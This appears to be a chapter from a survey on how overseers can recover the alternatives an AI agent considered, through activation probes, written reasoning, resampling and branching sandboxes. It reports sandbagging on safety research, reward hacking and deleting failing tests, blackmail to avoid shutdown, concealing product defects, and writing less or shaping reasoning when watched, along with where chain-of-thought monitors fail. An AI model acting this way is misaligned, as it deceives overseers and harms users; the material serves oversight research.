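Even a correct and influential plan may not determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped processing at a given layer, and repeated this for every layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle or late layer but no longer did in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*.

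The network still looked ahead in these positions. Probes could predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved, and patching the activations at that move's square still affected the output. But 87 per cent of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution.

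The preference does not seem to come from a badly chosen training target. When the researchers ran these puzzles through the search that normally generates Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93 per cent of its weight on the winning move. They suggest the network learned a caution that suits ordinary positions and carried it over to rare ones where it is a mistake.

An overseer can therefore make two mistakes. Someone who sees a sacrifice leading to checkmate in the look-ahead will expect the network to play it, but the network may play something else. Someone who sees only the quiet move may conclude that the network missed a checkmate it had found. The shop's agent could go wrong in the same way. Its activations might contain a correct forecast that the post is the cheapest option, while a habit of giving refunds overrides that forecast in the last layer. Retraining the agent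 to forecast better would then be wasted effort.

An overseer can guard against this by comparing the recovered plan with the network's output before the action is taken. A mismatch is a reason to look more closely, but it does not show that the output is wrong. In a tournament between versions of the policy network, the complete network was rated 2268 and the version that stopped one layer earlier 1670, so the last layer evidently corrects many more moves than it spoils. Steering also introduced some errors. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the unsteered network had failed, but failed 129 that the unsteered network had solved.

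### Beyond the board

These studies had advantages that an overseer of a shop's agent would lack. A board gives researchers a natural place to look for each part of a plan, and the rules give them a short list of possible moves to train a probe on. They can also check the plan they recover against a known solution. An agent that handles complaints has no board. Its designers could train a probe for each of the four actions in the shop example, but they could not list in advance everything an agent might do on the open web.

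Some of the mechanism is specific to small boards, even within Sokoban. On larger boards, the path channels fade as a route gets longer. In a simplified example where each step passes on 90 per cent of a value, about 35 per cent is left after ten squares and 12 per cent after twenty. Taufeeque and colleagues found that multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network, which had trained on boards 10 squares wide, solve a puzzle on a board 40 squares wide. Larger multipliers could make its plans chaotic. Their ability to diagnose and repair the failure is impressive evidence that they understood the mechanism, but they still cannot explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small and apparently irrelevant change to an obstacle sometimes changes its plan.

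They found the same main components in four more DRC networks that they trained independently, but they didn't study other architectures or games. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and preliminary results from a simple version of Pac-Man. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) examines the same question in *neural routing solvers*, which are networks that learn to construct routes.

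The general method of finding a candidate plan, changing it, and seeing whether behaviour changes to match should carry over best to other systems. The particular channels and kernels probably will not, because they depend on a memory shaped like the board. A complete list of the alternatives a network considered is even further off, since researchers have seen rival branches mainly in positions they chose or built to contain them. For language models, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes only limited evidence of internal planning, over a single line of text.

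## Reading alternatives from a language model's written reasoning

Unlike a Sokoban network, which can keep its plan only in its activations, a language model can also write its plan down. For example, before the shop's agent issues a refund, it may write several paragraphs in which it considers using a courier, works out that this would cost £22, and rejects the option. An overseer can read those paragraphs without training a probe, often before the agent acts.

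### Why the text is worth reading

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful information in a model's written reasoning. First, on hard enough tasks a transformer has to use the text as working memory, because a result computed in a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes something down and then reads it. Second, people can usually understand the text, because the model learned to write from human language. The second reason is less secure, since nothing in the architecture forces the words to keep their ordinary meanings.

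The other reason is propensity, which means that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This is a weaker basis for oversight because a model can lose that tendency. The case for reading the text is therefore strongest for plans that are harmful and difficult, such as sabotage that takes many steps and must go unnoticed. Comparing four ways to settle a complaint is easy, so the shop's overseer would be relying mostly on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning.

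Developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, so training puts less pressure on the model to make its written reasoning look good. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task, and have noted that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website. An overseer who saw only the transfer would not know why it happened.

A model's written reasoning can also help investigators after something goes wrong. In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an investigation into how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026), he wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

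### Predicting a decision and explaining it

An agent's written reasoning can help a reader predict what the agent will do even when it doesn't include the actual cause. Suppose the shop's agent refunds all cheap orders, and customers with cheap orders happen to write the angriest complaints. The agent's reasoning often mentions the customer's anger just before a refund. An overseer could use those remarks to predict refunds quite accurately and still wrongly conclude that anger causes them.

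Researchers call a text *faithful* if it reports the factors that produced the decision. *Monitorability* is a weaker property. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines it as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of testing its model GPT-6 Astra on matched versions of coding tasks. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the task was framed as safety research and about 16 per cent when framed as capabilities research. In most of the sessions where staff had first noticed the problem, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse. But even a brief ethical doubt in the text was a sign that the model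 would underperform. A monitor could use such a doubt as a warning even when the text did not contain the choice between trying hard and holding back.

Earlier tests used hints to measure such omissions. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether a model that used a hint also mentioned it. Exame (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later argued that this test is too strict, because a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

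### Cutting the text and continuing it

One way to find out whether a sentence influenced a decision is to remove it and let the model continue. Language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same beginning can lead to many different texts and decisions. *Resampling* uses this to estimate the influence of one sentence:

1. Cut the text just before the sentence.
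2. Have the model continue from the cut 100 times, each time to a final decision.
3. Put the sentence back and have the model continue from there another 100 times.
4. From the continuations in step 2, discard those that begin with a sentence of nearly the same meaning as the one removed.
5. Compare how often each decision occurs with and without the sentence.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, make the comparison with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(a) is the probability of decision a without the sentence and Q(a) its probability with the sentence, the divergence is

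D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / Q(a))

It is zero if the sentence makes no difference, and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

Suppose the shop's agent writes, "This customer has complained before, so a refund is safer." With that sentence in place, 80 of 100 continuations end in a refund and 20 in a resend. Without it, 62 end in a refund and 38 in a resend. But 40 of the continuations without it start by making the same point in other words, and 32 of those end in a refund. Discarding them leaves 30 refunds and 30 resends. The sentence's influence is therefore

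0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ 0.22

If the auditor had skipped step 4, the result would have been only 0.09. The divergence also doesn't show the direction of the change, so the auditor has to look at the percentages to see that the sentence made a refund more likely.

The continuations can contain alternatives that the original text never mentioned. If the agent sends a courier in 20 of them, it might well have done so the first time, even if it wrote nothing about couriers then. Each continuation also starts from the same text and includes nothing from the others. When a model compares several options in one paragraph, what it writes about one option can influence what it writes about the next.

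Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect text for each. The 20 texts averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work influenced the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations.

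An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, found instead that calculations matter most. The results probably differ because a calculation may be essential to the answer but already settled by an earlier plan. If the agent has decided to compare prices, it will almost certainly add up the courier's price, so removing the addition changes little because the model does it again.

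In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It began by multiplying five digits by four binary digits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is written as 110, not 0110. The model's chance of eventually getting the right answer fell between the sixth and twelfth sentences of its reasoning. In the thirteenth, it planned to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer there would have missed the change, since the model had not yet done the conversion. Resampling located the change of plan, and the continuations from just before it showed where the original approach tended to lead.

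The study covers few problems, and its authors call it preliminary. Resampling can also miss causes when either of two would be enough to produce the decision. If the agent has written down two good reasons for a refund, removing either one may leave the decision unchanged, so both will appear unimportant.

### Stated motives and inserted sentences

A model may also bring a deleted idea back later. If its sentence about the earlier complaints is deleted, the shop's agent might mention them again three sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore cuts the text again wherever the idea returns, and repeats this until the idea no longer comes back. The paper calls the number of cuts needed the sentence's *resilience*. If only 35 of the shop's 100 continuations end in a refund once the idea is gone for good, the measured influence rises from 0.22 to 0.48.

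The researchers used this method on a fictional scenario in which a model facing shutdown can blackmail an executive about an affair. They collected 20 texts ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. The texts included declarations such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

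Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the outcome. They disappeared after about one to four cuts, the lowest resilience of any category, and their influence was about 0.001 to 0.003. In a two-way choice like the shop's, starting from 80 per cent refunds, that corresponds to a change of two or three percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the sentences about self-preservation are more like justifications after the fact, and that the decision comes from noticing the leverage and working out how to use it.

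This is good evidence about the sentences but weaker evidence about the motive. The threat of shutdown was in the prompt, so it remained in context for every continuation and could have influenced the model even when the model didn't write about it. To test the motive, a researcher would have to remove the threat and see whether blackmail became less common.

Macar and colleagues also tested a shortcut. Instead of generating many continuations until the model produces a suitable sentence, an auditor could simply type one in. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage the model from threatening anyone, for example by expressing doubt or raising other options. Some they wrote by hand, and some came from another model or from a different text by the same model. For comparison, they had the model itself generate sentences with the same meaning at that point. They then checked the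 text immediately around the insertion in two scenarios, one about blackmail and one about whistleblowing:

| Where the sentence came from | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| same model, different text | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
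| resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

The differences in the table are modest, especially for blackmail, but those in the final decision were large. Inserted sentences from the first three sources changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing very little. Resampled sentences changed it much more, and for some targets eliminated the behaviour. Models seem to follow a foreign sentence briefly and then return to their earlier course. So if an auditor types "a courier might be better" into the agent's reasoning and the refund still goes ahead, the auditor has learned little about how seriously the agent would take a courier if it had raised the idea itself.

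Resampling can also trace an influence that the text never mentions. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and chose 40 questions where a wrong hint changed its answers. For each, they took a text that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied increasingly long openings of that text into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. The more text they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had biased many small choices about what to recall and whether to reconsider.

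Models given a hint also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often in these texts. Models often write that word before reconsidering the problem, so a hidden influence may change which alternative a model chooses and also reduce how many it writes down.

The same researchers studied a model that decided whether to interview job candidates. The résumés differed only in the candidates' names, which suggested different sexes or ethnicities. Models almost never mention such attributes as reasons, but the names changed which other considerations appeared. Overqualification was one of the most common considerations that led to a rejection. An auditor who read a single text would find this objection reasonable, and would have to compare many texts to discover that the model raised it more readily for some names than for others.

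### A thinner record

All these methods need a text that contains the relevant reasoning. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues warned that models might not always produce such text. They thought that more training on final results could make the reasoning less readable, that rewarding short or presentable reasoning could make it less informative, and that new architectures might not need to write it out. In May 2026, Jordan Taylor of AISI wrote, as a personal view, that AI systems that deliberately did bad things could still usually be caught, for instance by reading their reasoning.

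Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that by December many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated. One of their tests measures how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

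This weakens the argument from necessity, because written reasoning is optional for more tasks. However, the figures do not apply directly to planning. A student's 40 minutes may include a lot of searching that a model can skip if it recognises the type of problem, so the time does not measure how many dependent steps the model took. Some long tasks probably still require written reasoning.

Models can also control the text better. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers and university colleagues published a benchmark of more than 13,000 tasks in which a model has to solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives the range for 13 models as 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of instructions followed. Six months later came OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document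 for that model. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports these results from the card:

| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The March figures are not limited to texts of that length, so comparing figures within the table is safer. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content but still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words.

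A model that can alter its written reasoning does not necessarily do so to deceive. The Russian business magazine Инк, summarising an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, reports that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. But in one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning was enough to make it write less.

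More text does not always help a monitor detect violations. Exame describes a simulated security exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. AISI ran the test, and OpenAI published the figures in a system card. The card does not include the number of records or a reason for the higher miss rate.

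One possible reason is that the reasoning contained a plausible excuse for each action and the monitor accepted it. Another is that two models from the same family share blind spots, a risk AISI raises. At OpenAI's request, the institute had temporarily used only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which made monitors harder to compare. The two percentages also leave out false alarms. A monitor that became more lenient about everything would miss more violations without being worse at telling good actions from bad ones.

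In other published tests, however, the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor of actions alone had missed. For now it seems sensible to have one monitor judge the actions before it sees any reasoning, and a second monitor judge the actions and reasoning together. If the second dismisses an alarm that the first raised, a person can check whether the reasoning contains a fact that justifies the actions or only an excuse.

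### Training the text to carry more

Developers have some control over how much a model's written reasoning reveals. OpenAI research found that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to reach the same result, so developers who want to save money will tend to prefer short reasoning.

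Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training to restore what such pressures remove. They reward a model when its reasoning carries information about its output that the prompt alone does not. The model produces several texts for the same prompt x. If text z led to output o, the reward is

r = (1/|o|) [ln π(o | x, z) − ln(average of π(o | x, z′) over all the sampled texts z′)]

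where π is the probability that the model assigns to the output and |o| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose the shop's agent has written two texts, one in favour of a refund and one in favour of a courier, and that its output is a single token. It gives a refund with probability 0.9 after the first text and 0.1 after the second. A refund after the first text then earns ln(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.59. If both texts were vague and left the probability at 0.5, the reward would be zero.

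A model could cheat by inventing a private code that links texts to outputs. The method discourages this by penalising changes to the outputs that follow a given text. It needs no examples of bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor, so it does not teach the model what a particular monitor flags.

They tested the new training on models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative. One was a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects. Before the new training, it denied the defect in 55.6 per cent of the relevant conversations, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught 39.5 per cent of the denials. Afterwards, it denied the defect in 24.5 per cent, and the monitor caught 93.1 per cent of those denials. Another was a coding model that cheated on its tests. Its cheating rate fell from 86.3 to 26.6 per cent, and the monitor's detection rate rose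 from 1.4 to 37.4 per cent, with few additional false alarms.

A third model had learned to keep its reasoning short. On a set of science questions, the new training recovered 56.3 per cent of the lost monitorability, as scored by another language model, and kept 80.2 per cent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 23.6 per cent of the lost monitorability. The method also helped models that had not been degraded. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, a small monitor predicted whether an answer would be safe with 70.2 per cent balanced accuracy, up from 60.5 per cent (guessing scores 50).

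These results are encouraging, but much of the improvement came from changes in the model's behaviour. Anwar and colleagues distinguish *revelation*, in which the model does the same thing but exposes it, from *replacement*, in which it reasons and acts differently. In the coding case, the rise in correct programs came mainly from replacement. This is good for safety, but it does not help an auditor find out what the original model was considering.

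The training also did little to make the text more influential. On one set of science questions, the researchers looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. Such passages appeared in 41.9 per cent of the undegraded model's texts before training and at most 45.5 per cent afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. All the experiments used models that are small by current standards, and the researchers have not yet shown that the gains hold for stronger agents whose reasoning became uninformative on its own.

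### Reasoning that never becomes text

A model can also reason without words. In *latent* reasoning, it feeds its last layer's activations back in as the next input instead of writing a token and reading it back. Long chains of steps then don't have to pass through text. This also takes less computation, because a few latent steps can replace many words.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared the two kinds of reasoning in versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They first trained the models to exploit hints from the user that gave the correct answer to a question. They then added such hints to questions and counted a model as relying on the hint if its answer changed to match. Various monitors had to detect this reliance without seeing how the model answered without the hint.

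The type of question mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or latent. In school mathematics, the last written calculation contradicted the final answer in 79 per cent of the cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4 per cent of the others, and a reader could spot the contradiction. On common-sense questions, the corresponding mismatch occurred in 26 per cent of hint-reliant cases and 7 per cent of the others, because it is easy to write something plausible in support of almost any answer. When the researchers created a mismatch artificially by pairing the hint-reliant answers with reasoning from other questions, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

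Decisions like the shop's are probably closer to common-sense questions. There are reasonable arguments for a refund, a courier and the post, so an agent that chose for a hidden reason would seldom have to contradict itself. The evidence should be clearest where the reasoning includes figures that anyone can check, such as prices.

In most of the tests, the most reliable monitor was a probe on the activations at the answer, which worked for both written and latent reasoning. The researchers also translated latent states back into words. A monitor trained on these translations did about as well for mathematics as one that read ordinary written reasoning, but the translations for common sense were mostly unreadable. Monitors of latent reasoning also transferred poorly to a second set of common-sense questions, where one probe scored 0.53.

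The study is therefore some evidence that overseers could still monitor a model that stopped writing its reasoning down, if they had access to its activations. But the researchers used the monitors to answer only one yes-or-no question, which they had chosen in advance and had labelled examples for. These monitors cannot show an auditor an alternative they didn't know to ask about, as written reasoning does when it mentions that the agent rejected a courier because of the price.

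## Running each alternative in its own copy of the environment

If an agent can carry out each alternative in an isolated copy of its environment, compare the results and keep one, an overseer does not have to read the alternatives out of the planner. The overseer can inspect changed files and test results instead of predictions about them, so errors in the planner's world model matter much less. This is most practical for agents that write software, because their environment is mostly files and programs on one computer.

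### Branch contexts

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, call such a copy a *branch context*. It consists of a private view of the files and a group of processes (running programs) whose effects should stay inside it. It goes through four steps:

1. **Fork.** The system freezes the original files and creates several sibling branches from them. It does not copy any files yet.
2. **Explore.** The siblings run at the same time. When a branch first changes a file, the system copies that file into the branch's private layer and makes the change there, which is called *copy-on-write*. If the branch deletes a file, the system adds a marker to the layer that hides the original.
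3. **Commit or abort.** If a branch succeeds, the system applies its deletions and changed files to the parent. If it fails, the system discards its layer.
4. **Invalidate the siblings.** The first branch to commit wins. The others become invalid because they started from files that are now out of date.

Branches can also be nested. An agent might try three strategies and fork two variants of each. A variant commits its changes only to the strategy it was forked from, and the original files do not change until a strategy commits.

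Because each branch has its own layer, the system does not have to hide and restore facts in a shared memory, as STRIPS did.

Wang and Zheng measured the speed of BranchFS, their file system for branches. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the original directory held 100 files or 10,000. Committing took 0.3 milliseconds for a kilobyte of changes and 2.1 for a megabyte, while aborting took 0.3 and 0.9 milliseconds for the same amounts. These times are negligible beside a language model's reply, which takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. BranchFS read files at 1,655 megabytes a second, compared with 8,800 without it, although a faster mode for unchanged files reached 7,236.

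These figures cover only files. The design would control processes through an addition to Linux called branch(), which was still a proposal. Until it exists, something else has to stop a program in one branch from interfering with a program in another.

### Two repairs side by side

Suppose a bug in the shop's software makes it refund the £4 delivery charge twice when an order comes in two parcels, which causes one of the software's tests to fail. The agent forks two branches, correcting the calculation in branch A and deleting the failing test in branch B. Branch B is ready first, so if the first commit wins, the shop keeps the bug and loses the test that detected it.

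An inspector who compares the branches before either commits can see the difference:

| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed files | the refund calculation | none |
| Deleted files | none | the failing test |
| Tests left in the branch | all pass | all pass |
| Original tests, run by the inspector | all pass | one fails |
| Delivery refund on a two-parcel order | £4 | £8 |

The agent would report the same test results for both branches. The inspector has to look at the deletions, or run the original tests in both copies, to find out that B repaired nothing. The comparison is fair because both branches started from the same frozen files.

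As an alternative to racing, the software library that accompanies BranchFS can run every candidate and commit the one with the highest score, or have a judge choose between candidates in pairs. Both methods leave time for an inspection. They also make it easier to tell whether an alternative influenced the choice, because an auditor can check the scores against the selection rule. But the copies contain only what the agent tried, so if it thought of a third repair and dismissed it, there is no branch to inspect.

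### Many versions of one database

The shop keeps its orders in a database, which needs branches too. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to find a new crew for a delayed flight. The agent prepares several hypothetical sets of changes, each with dozens of updates to various databases, and a person chooses among them. At Neon, a company whose database supports branching, agents created 20 times more branches than people did and performed 50 times more rollbacks.

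Most of these branches share perhaps 90 per cent of their data. Copying the whole database for each would use far too many resources, so the system should store the common data once while keeping each branch's effects separate. Liu and colleagues call this *multi-world isolation*.

Ordinary databases can undo a group of changes, but like early truth maintenance systems, they cannot hold two alternatives side by side. They have to discard one before they can try the next.

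*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of branching a database on five kinds of work that agents might do. None completed all five within the two-hour limit for each. Neon gives every branch its own computing resources, which keeps reads fast, but it was about 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and allowed only 20 live branches at once. Dolt runs all its branches on one server, and its reads were up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. *Git4Data* (2026) reports a later system in which 1,000 agents each forked the database at the same time. Each fork added negligible overhead, and the main bottleneck was the computing power and disk access that the branches shared.

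Among the systems Ang and colleagues compared, only Dolt fully supported listing the differences between two branches, and none could run a single query across several. For an inspector, these are the more important limits in the comparison. To find out which of 50 branches would pay out the most in refunds, an inspector would have to query each one and combine the answers.

### Reusing a result from a branch

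Some systems start branches only to save time. In *speculative execution*, a computer begins work that may turn out not to be needed. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. While the agent's language model is still writing its next action, a second model predicts that action or a later one. The system runs the predicted actions in isolated forks, and if a prediction is right, its result may be ready as soon as the agent requests it.

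The system must not reuse a result that the agent would not have got by acting normally. It therefore accepts a fork f only if

[â_f = a] ∧ [ν(S_f) = ν(S)]

where â_f is the guessed action, a is the action the agent actually chose, and ν(S_f) and ν(S) are the versions of the files from which the fork started and from which the agent is now acting. The actions must match in full, including their arguments.

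For example, the system might start the shop's tests in a fork while the agent is still working on the refund calculation. If the agent then changes a line and asks for the same tests, the system discards the result and runs the tests again because the version has changed. If the agent had only read a file, the version would be the same and the system could use the result.

In replays of recorded runs, the method reduced total time by an average of 11.8 per cent when the agent's model generated text slowly and 32.5 per cent when it generated text fast. Most forks were wasted, and even with 32 guesses, the right next action was among them only 23.7 per cent of the time. Another model proposed these forks, so an auditor should not mistake them for alternatives that the agent considered.

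The version check also helps with inspection, since two branches are directly comparable only if they started from the same version. But it covers only files, so the versions will still match if the courier's website changes its price between two runs.

### What leaks between copies

Branches with separate files can still affect one another in several ways.

A running program's memory has to agree with its files. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that if a system restores only the files, the program's memory still holds contents that no longer exist. Their system saves and restores files and memory together, and a restore takes about two milliseconds. In BranchFS, a file can also be a link to a location outside the branch, and changes made through that link would affect a file that other branches can see.

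Agents repeat a lot of work, so storing answers and sharing them between branches can save computation. When Liu and colleagues had a model write 50 queries for the same task, the distinct parts often made up less than 10 to 20 per cent of the total. But a shared cache can mix up branches, a mistake that de Kleer's labels prevented. If the cache does not record which branch an answer came from, a customer's balance from a branch with a refund could turn up in a branch without one.

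Branches on one machine also compete for its processor and disk. In Ang and colleagues' tests, Dolt's total read speed stopped rising at four active branches. A repair may therefore time out only because other branches were using the machine, so an inspector should rerun that branch by itself.

Copying an environment can also duplicate permissions. Suppose a manager gives the agent a single-use approval for a large refund. If the agent uses it and the system then restores an earlier copy, the approval looks unused again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted it again in both trials. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse. The list has to be kept outside the branches, or restoring a copy would erase it too.

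Some remote services cannot be branched. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies an agent's local files and processes but blocks the copy from using a remote service that has no branches of its own. This keeps the branches separate, but the agent cannot test any plan that depends on that service.

Branches can also share information through the agent's context window, the text its language model receives as input. If the agent reads the results of branch A before it starts branch B, the second attempt is not independent of the first, even if their files are separate. Planarian deliberately shares such information. When it restores an earlier state, it shows the agent which state that is and how previous attempts from there turned out. Without this information, the agent might rely on a file that no longer exists or repeat a failed plan. In the video game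 Mario, an agent that could go back scored 15 times as much as one that could not.

Sharing results in this way makes sense when the aim is to finish a task. But if an overseer wants to compare two plans fairly, it is better to give each branch its own copy of the context from the decision point and have something other than the two agents compare the results.

### Emails, payments and other people

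Suppose the agent tries two ways of settling a complaint. In one branch, it emails the customer to promise a courier, and in the other it emails to promise a refund. If it keeps the refund branch, the system can delete the courier branch's files, but the customer still has both emails.

In *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, Nakajima (2026) separates claims that are easy to confuse when someone forks a run from its log. One is that the log is enough to rebuild the program's state at the fork. Another is that the agent can safely continue from there. A much stronger claim is that the outside world is as it would have been if the discarded part of the run had never happened. The first claim held at all 317,296 possible fork points in 5,540 public logs, but 36,251 of those points fell between a request to a model and its result, where it was not safe to continue. The logs also included 121 forks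 that people or programs had actually made. None crossed an outside effect, so they provide little evidence about the hard cases.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can itself cause harm. Zheng and colleagues had an agent make a payment in a simulated bank, restored the agent to a point before the payment, and let it continue. It paid twice in all ten trials, but never in ten trials without a restore. Banks can recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the language model wrote a new number each time.

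One way to handle outside actions is to hold back every email until a branch commits, which Wang and Zheng suggest as future work. This works for notifications but not for questions, because the agent may be unable to continue until the customer replies. A simulated customer could reply instead, but that reply would be a forecast of the real customer's reaction, and the overseer should treat it as one.

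The system could also undo an action with a second one, called a *compensating action*. Planarian's prototype does this for databases by saving the old values before each change, and it rejects any request that it cannot make reversible in this way. Even when compensation succeeds, other people and programs may have reacted before it happens, as Nakajima notes. For example, a customer may have spent the day at home waiting for a courier, which an apology from the shop cannot undo.

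Few agent systems offer even a rollback mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and state over long periods, found one in only 27 of 435 works.

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, start from the fact that an agent often works in applications that nobody on its side can copy or restore. Their system, TaskVM, does not run alternatives in parallel. Instead, it keeps a record of what the agent must achieve and what it must leave alone. The record has three parts: the desired state, the preserved state, and the observed state, which is what the applications currently show. A task counts as complete only if

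(S_observed ⊨ S_desired) ∧ (S_observed ⊨ S_preserve)

which means that the observed state satisfies both of the others. For example, the shop's manager might want a delivery moved from Tuesday to Wednesday on the courier's website. Wednesday is the desired date, and the customer's address is something to preserve. After the agent has finished, a separate verifier checks new screenshots for both, so the agent's own report is not enough to close the task.

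TaskVM also classifies past actions by whether they can be undone. Clearing a draft is reversible, sending a message is compensatable because a second message can cancel it, and completing a payment is irreversible. If the manager asks to go back, the system shows which steps it can undo or compensate for and which it cannot.

TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 for an ordinary agent using the same model, a small gain given that it took about 2.2 times as long. The difference was clearer in tasks that required restoring an earlier state, where TaskVM succeeded in four of six trials and the ordinary agent in none of three. The verifier can check only what appears on the screen, and in these tests it used the same language model as the agent, so the two could make the same mistake.

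### Keeping the branches that lost

Most of these systems delete rejected branches as soon as they can. BranchFS discards a branch's layer when the branch aborts, and DeltaBox deletes saved states that the agent's search can no longer return to. This saves space but removes the rejected alternatives an auditor would want to see.

Showing only the successful branch can also make a repair look better than it is. Suppose a faulty repair has a 5 per cent chance of passing the shop's tests by luck. If the agent tries 20 independent faulty repairs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. An auditor who sees only the branch that passed cannot distinguish it from a repair that worked the first time. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) addresses the same problem in AI systems that run experiments and write scientific papers. Its method examines the code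 and logs of every attempted run, as well as the system's paper, to find out whether the system reported only its best result.

Keeping every file change from each branch takes little storage, but keeping every memory state soon takes a lot. Dong and colleagues found that when an agent searched for code repairs, each step changed on average about 0.005 per cent of the file data and 12.2 per cent of the memory. With 10 gigabytes of files and 1 gigabyte of memory, that would be about half a megabyte of file changes and 122 megabytes of memory per step.

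Databases involve a similar trade-off. In one test, Ang and colleagues created ten branches and discarded them all. Dolt kept the branches' history and used 63.6 megabytes of extra storage. Neon reclaimed the space and reported no extra storage, although it updated its storage figures too rarely for them to be exact.

Most audits would probably require only each branch's file changes, its logs, the version it started from and the reason for rejecting it, so the memory could be deleted. The starting version is included because the changes are of little use without the files they apply to. Even this smaller archive could contain customers' addresses and working passwords, so the shop would have to restrict access to it and decide when to delete it.

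## Whether there is a fact about what an unchosen action would have done

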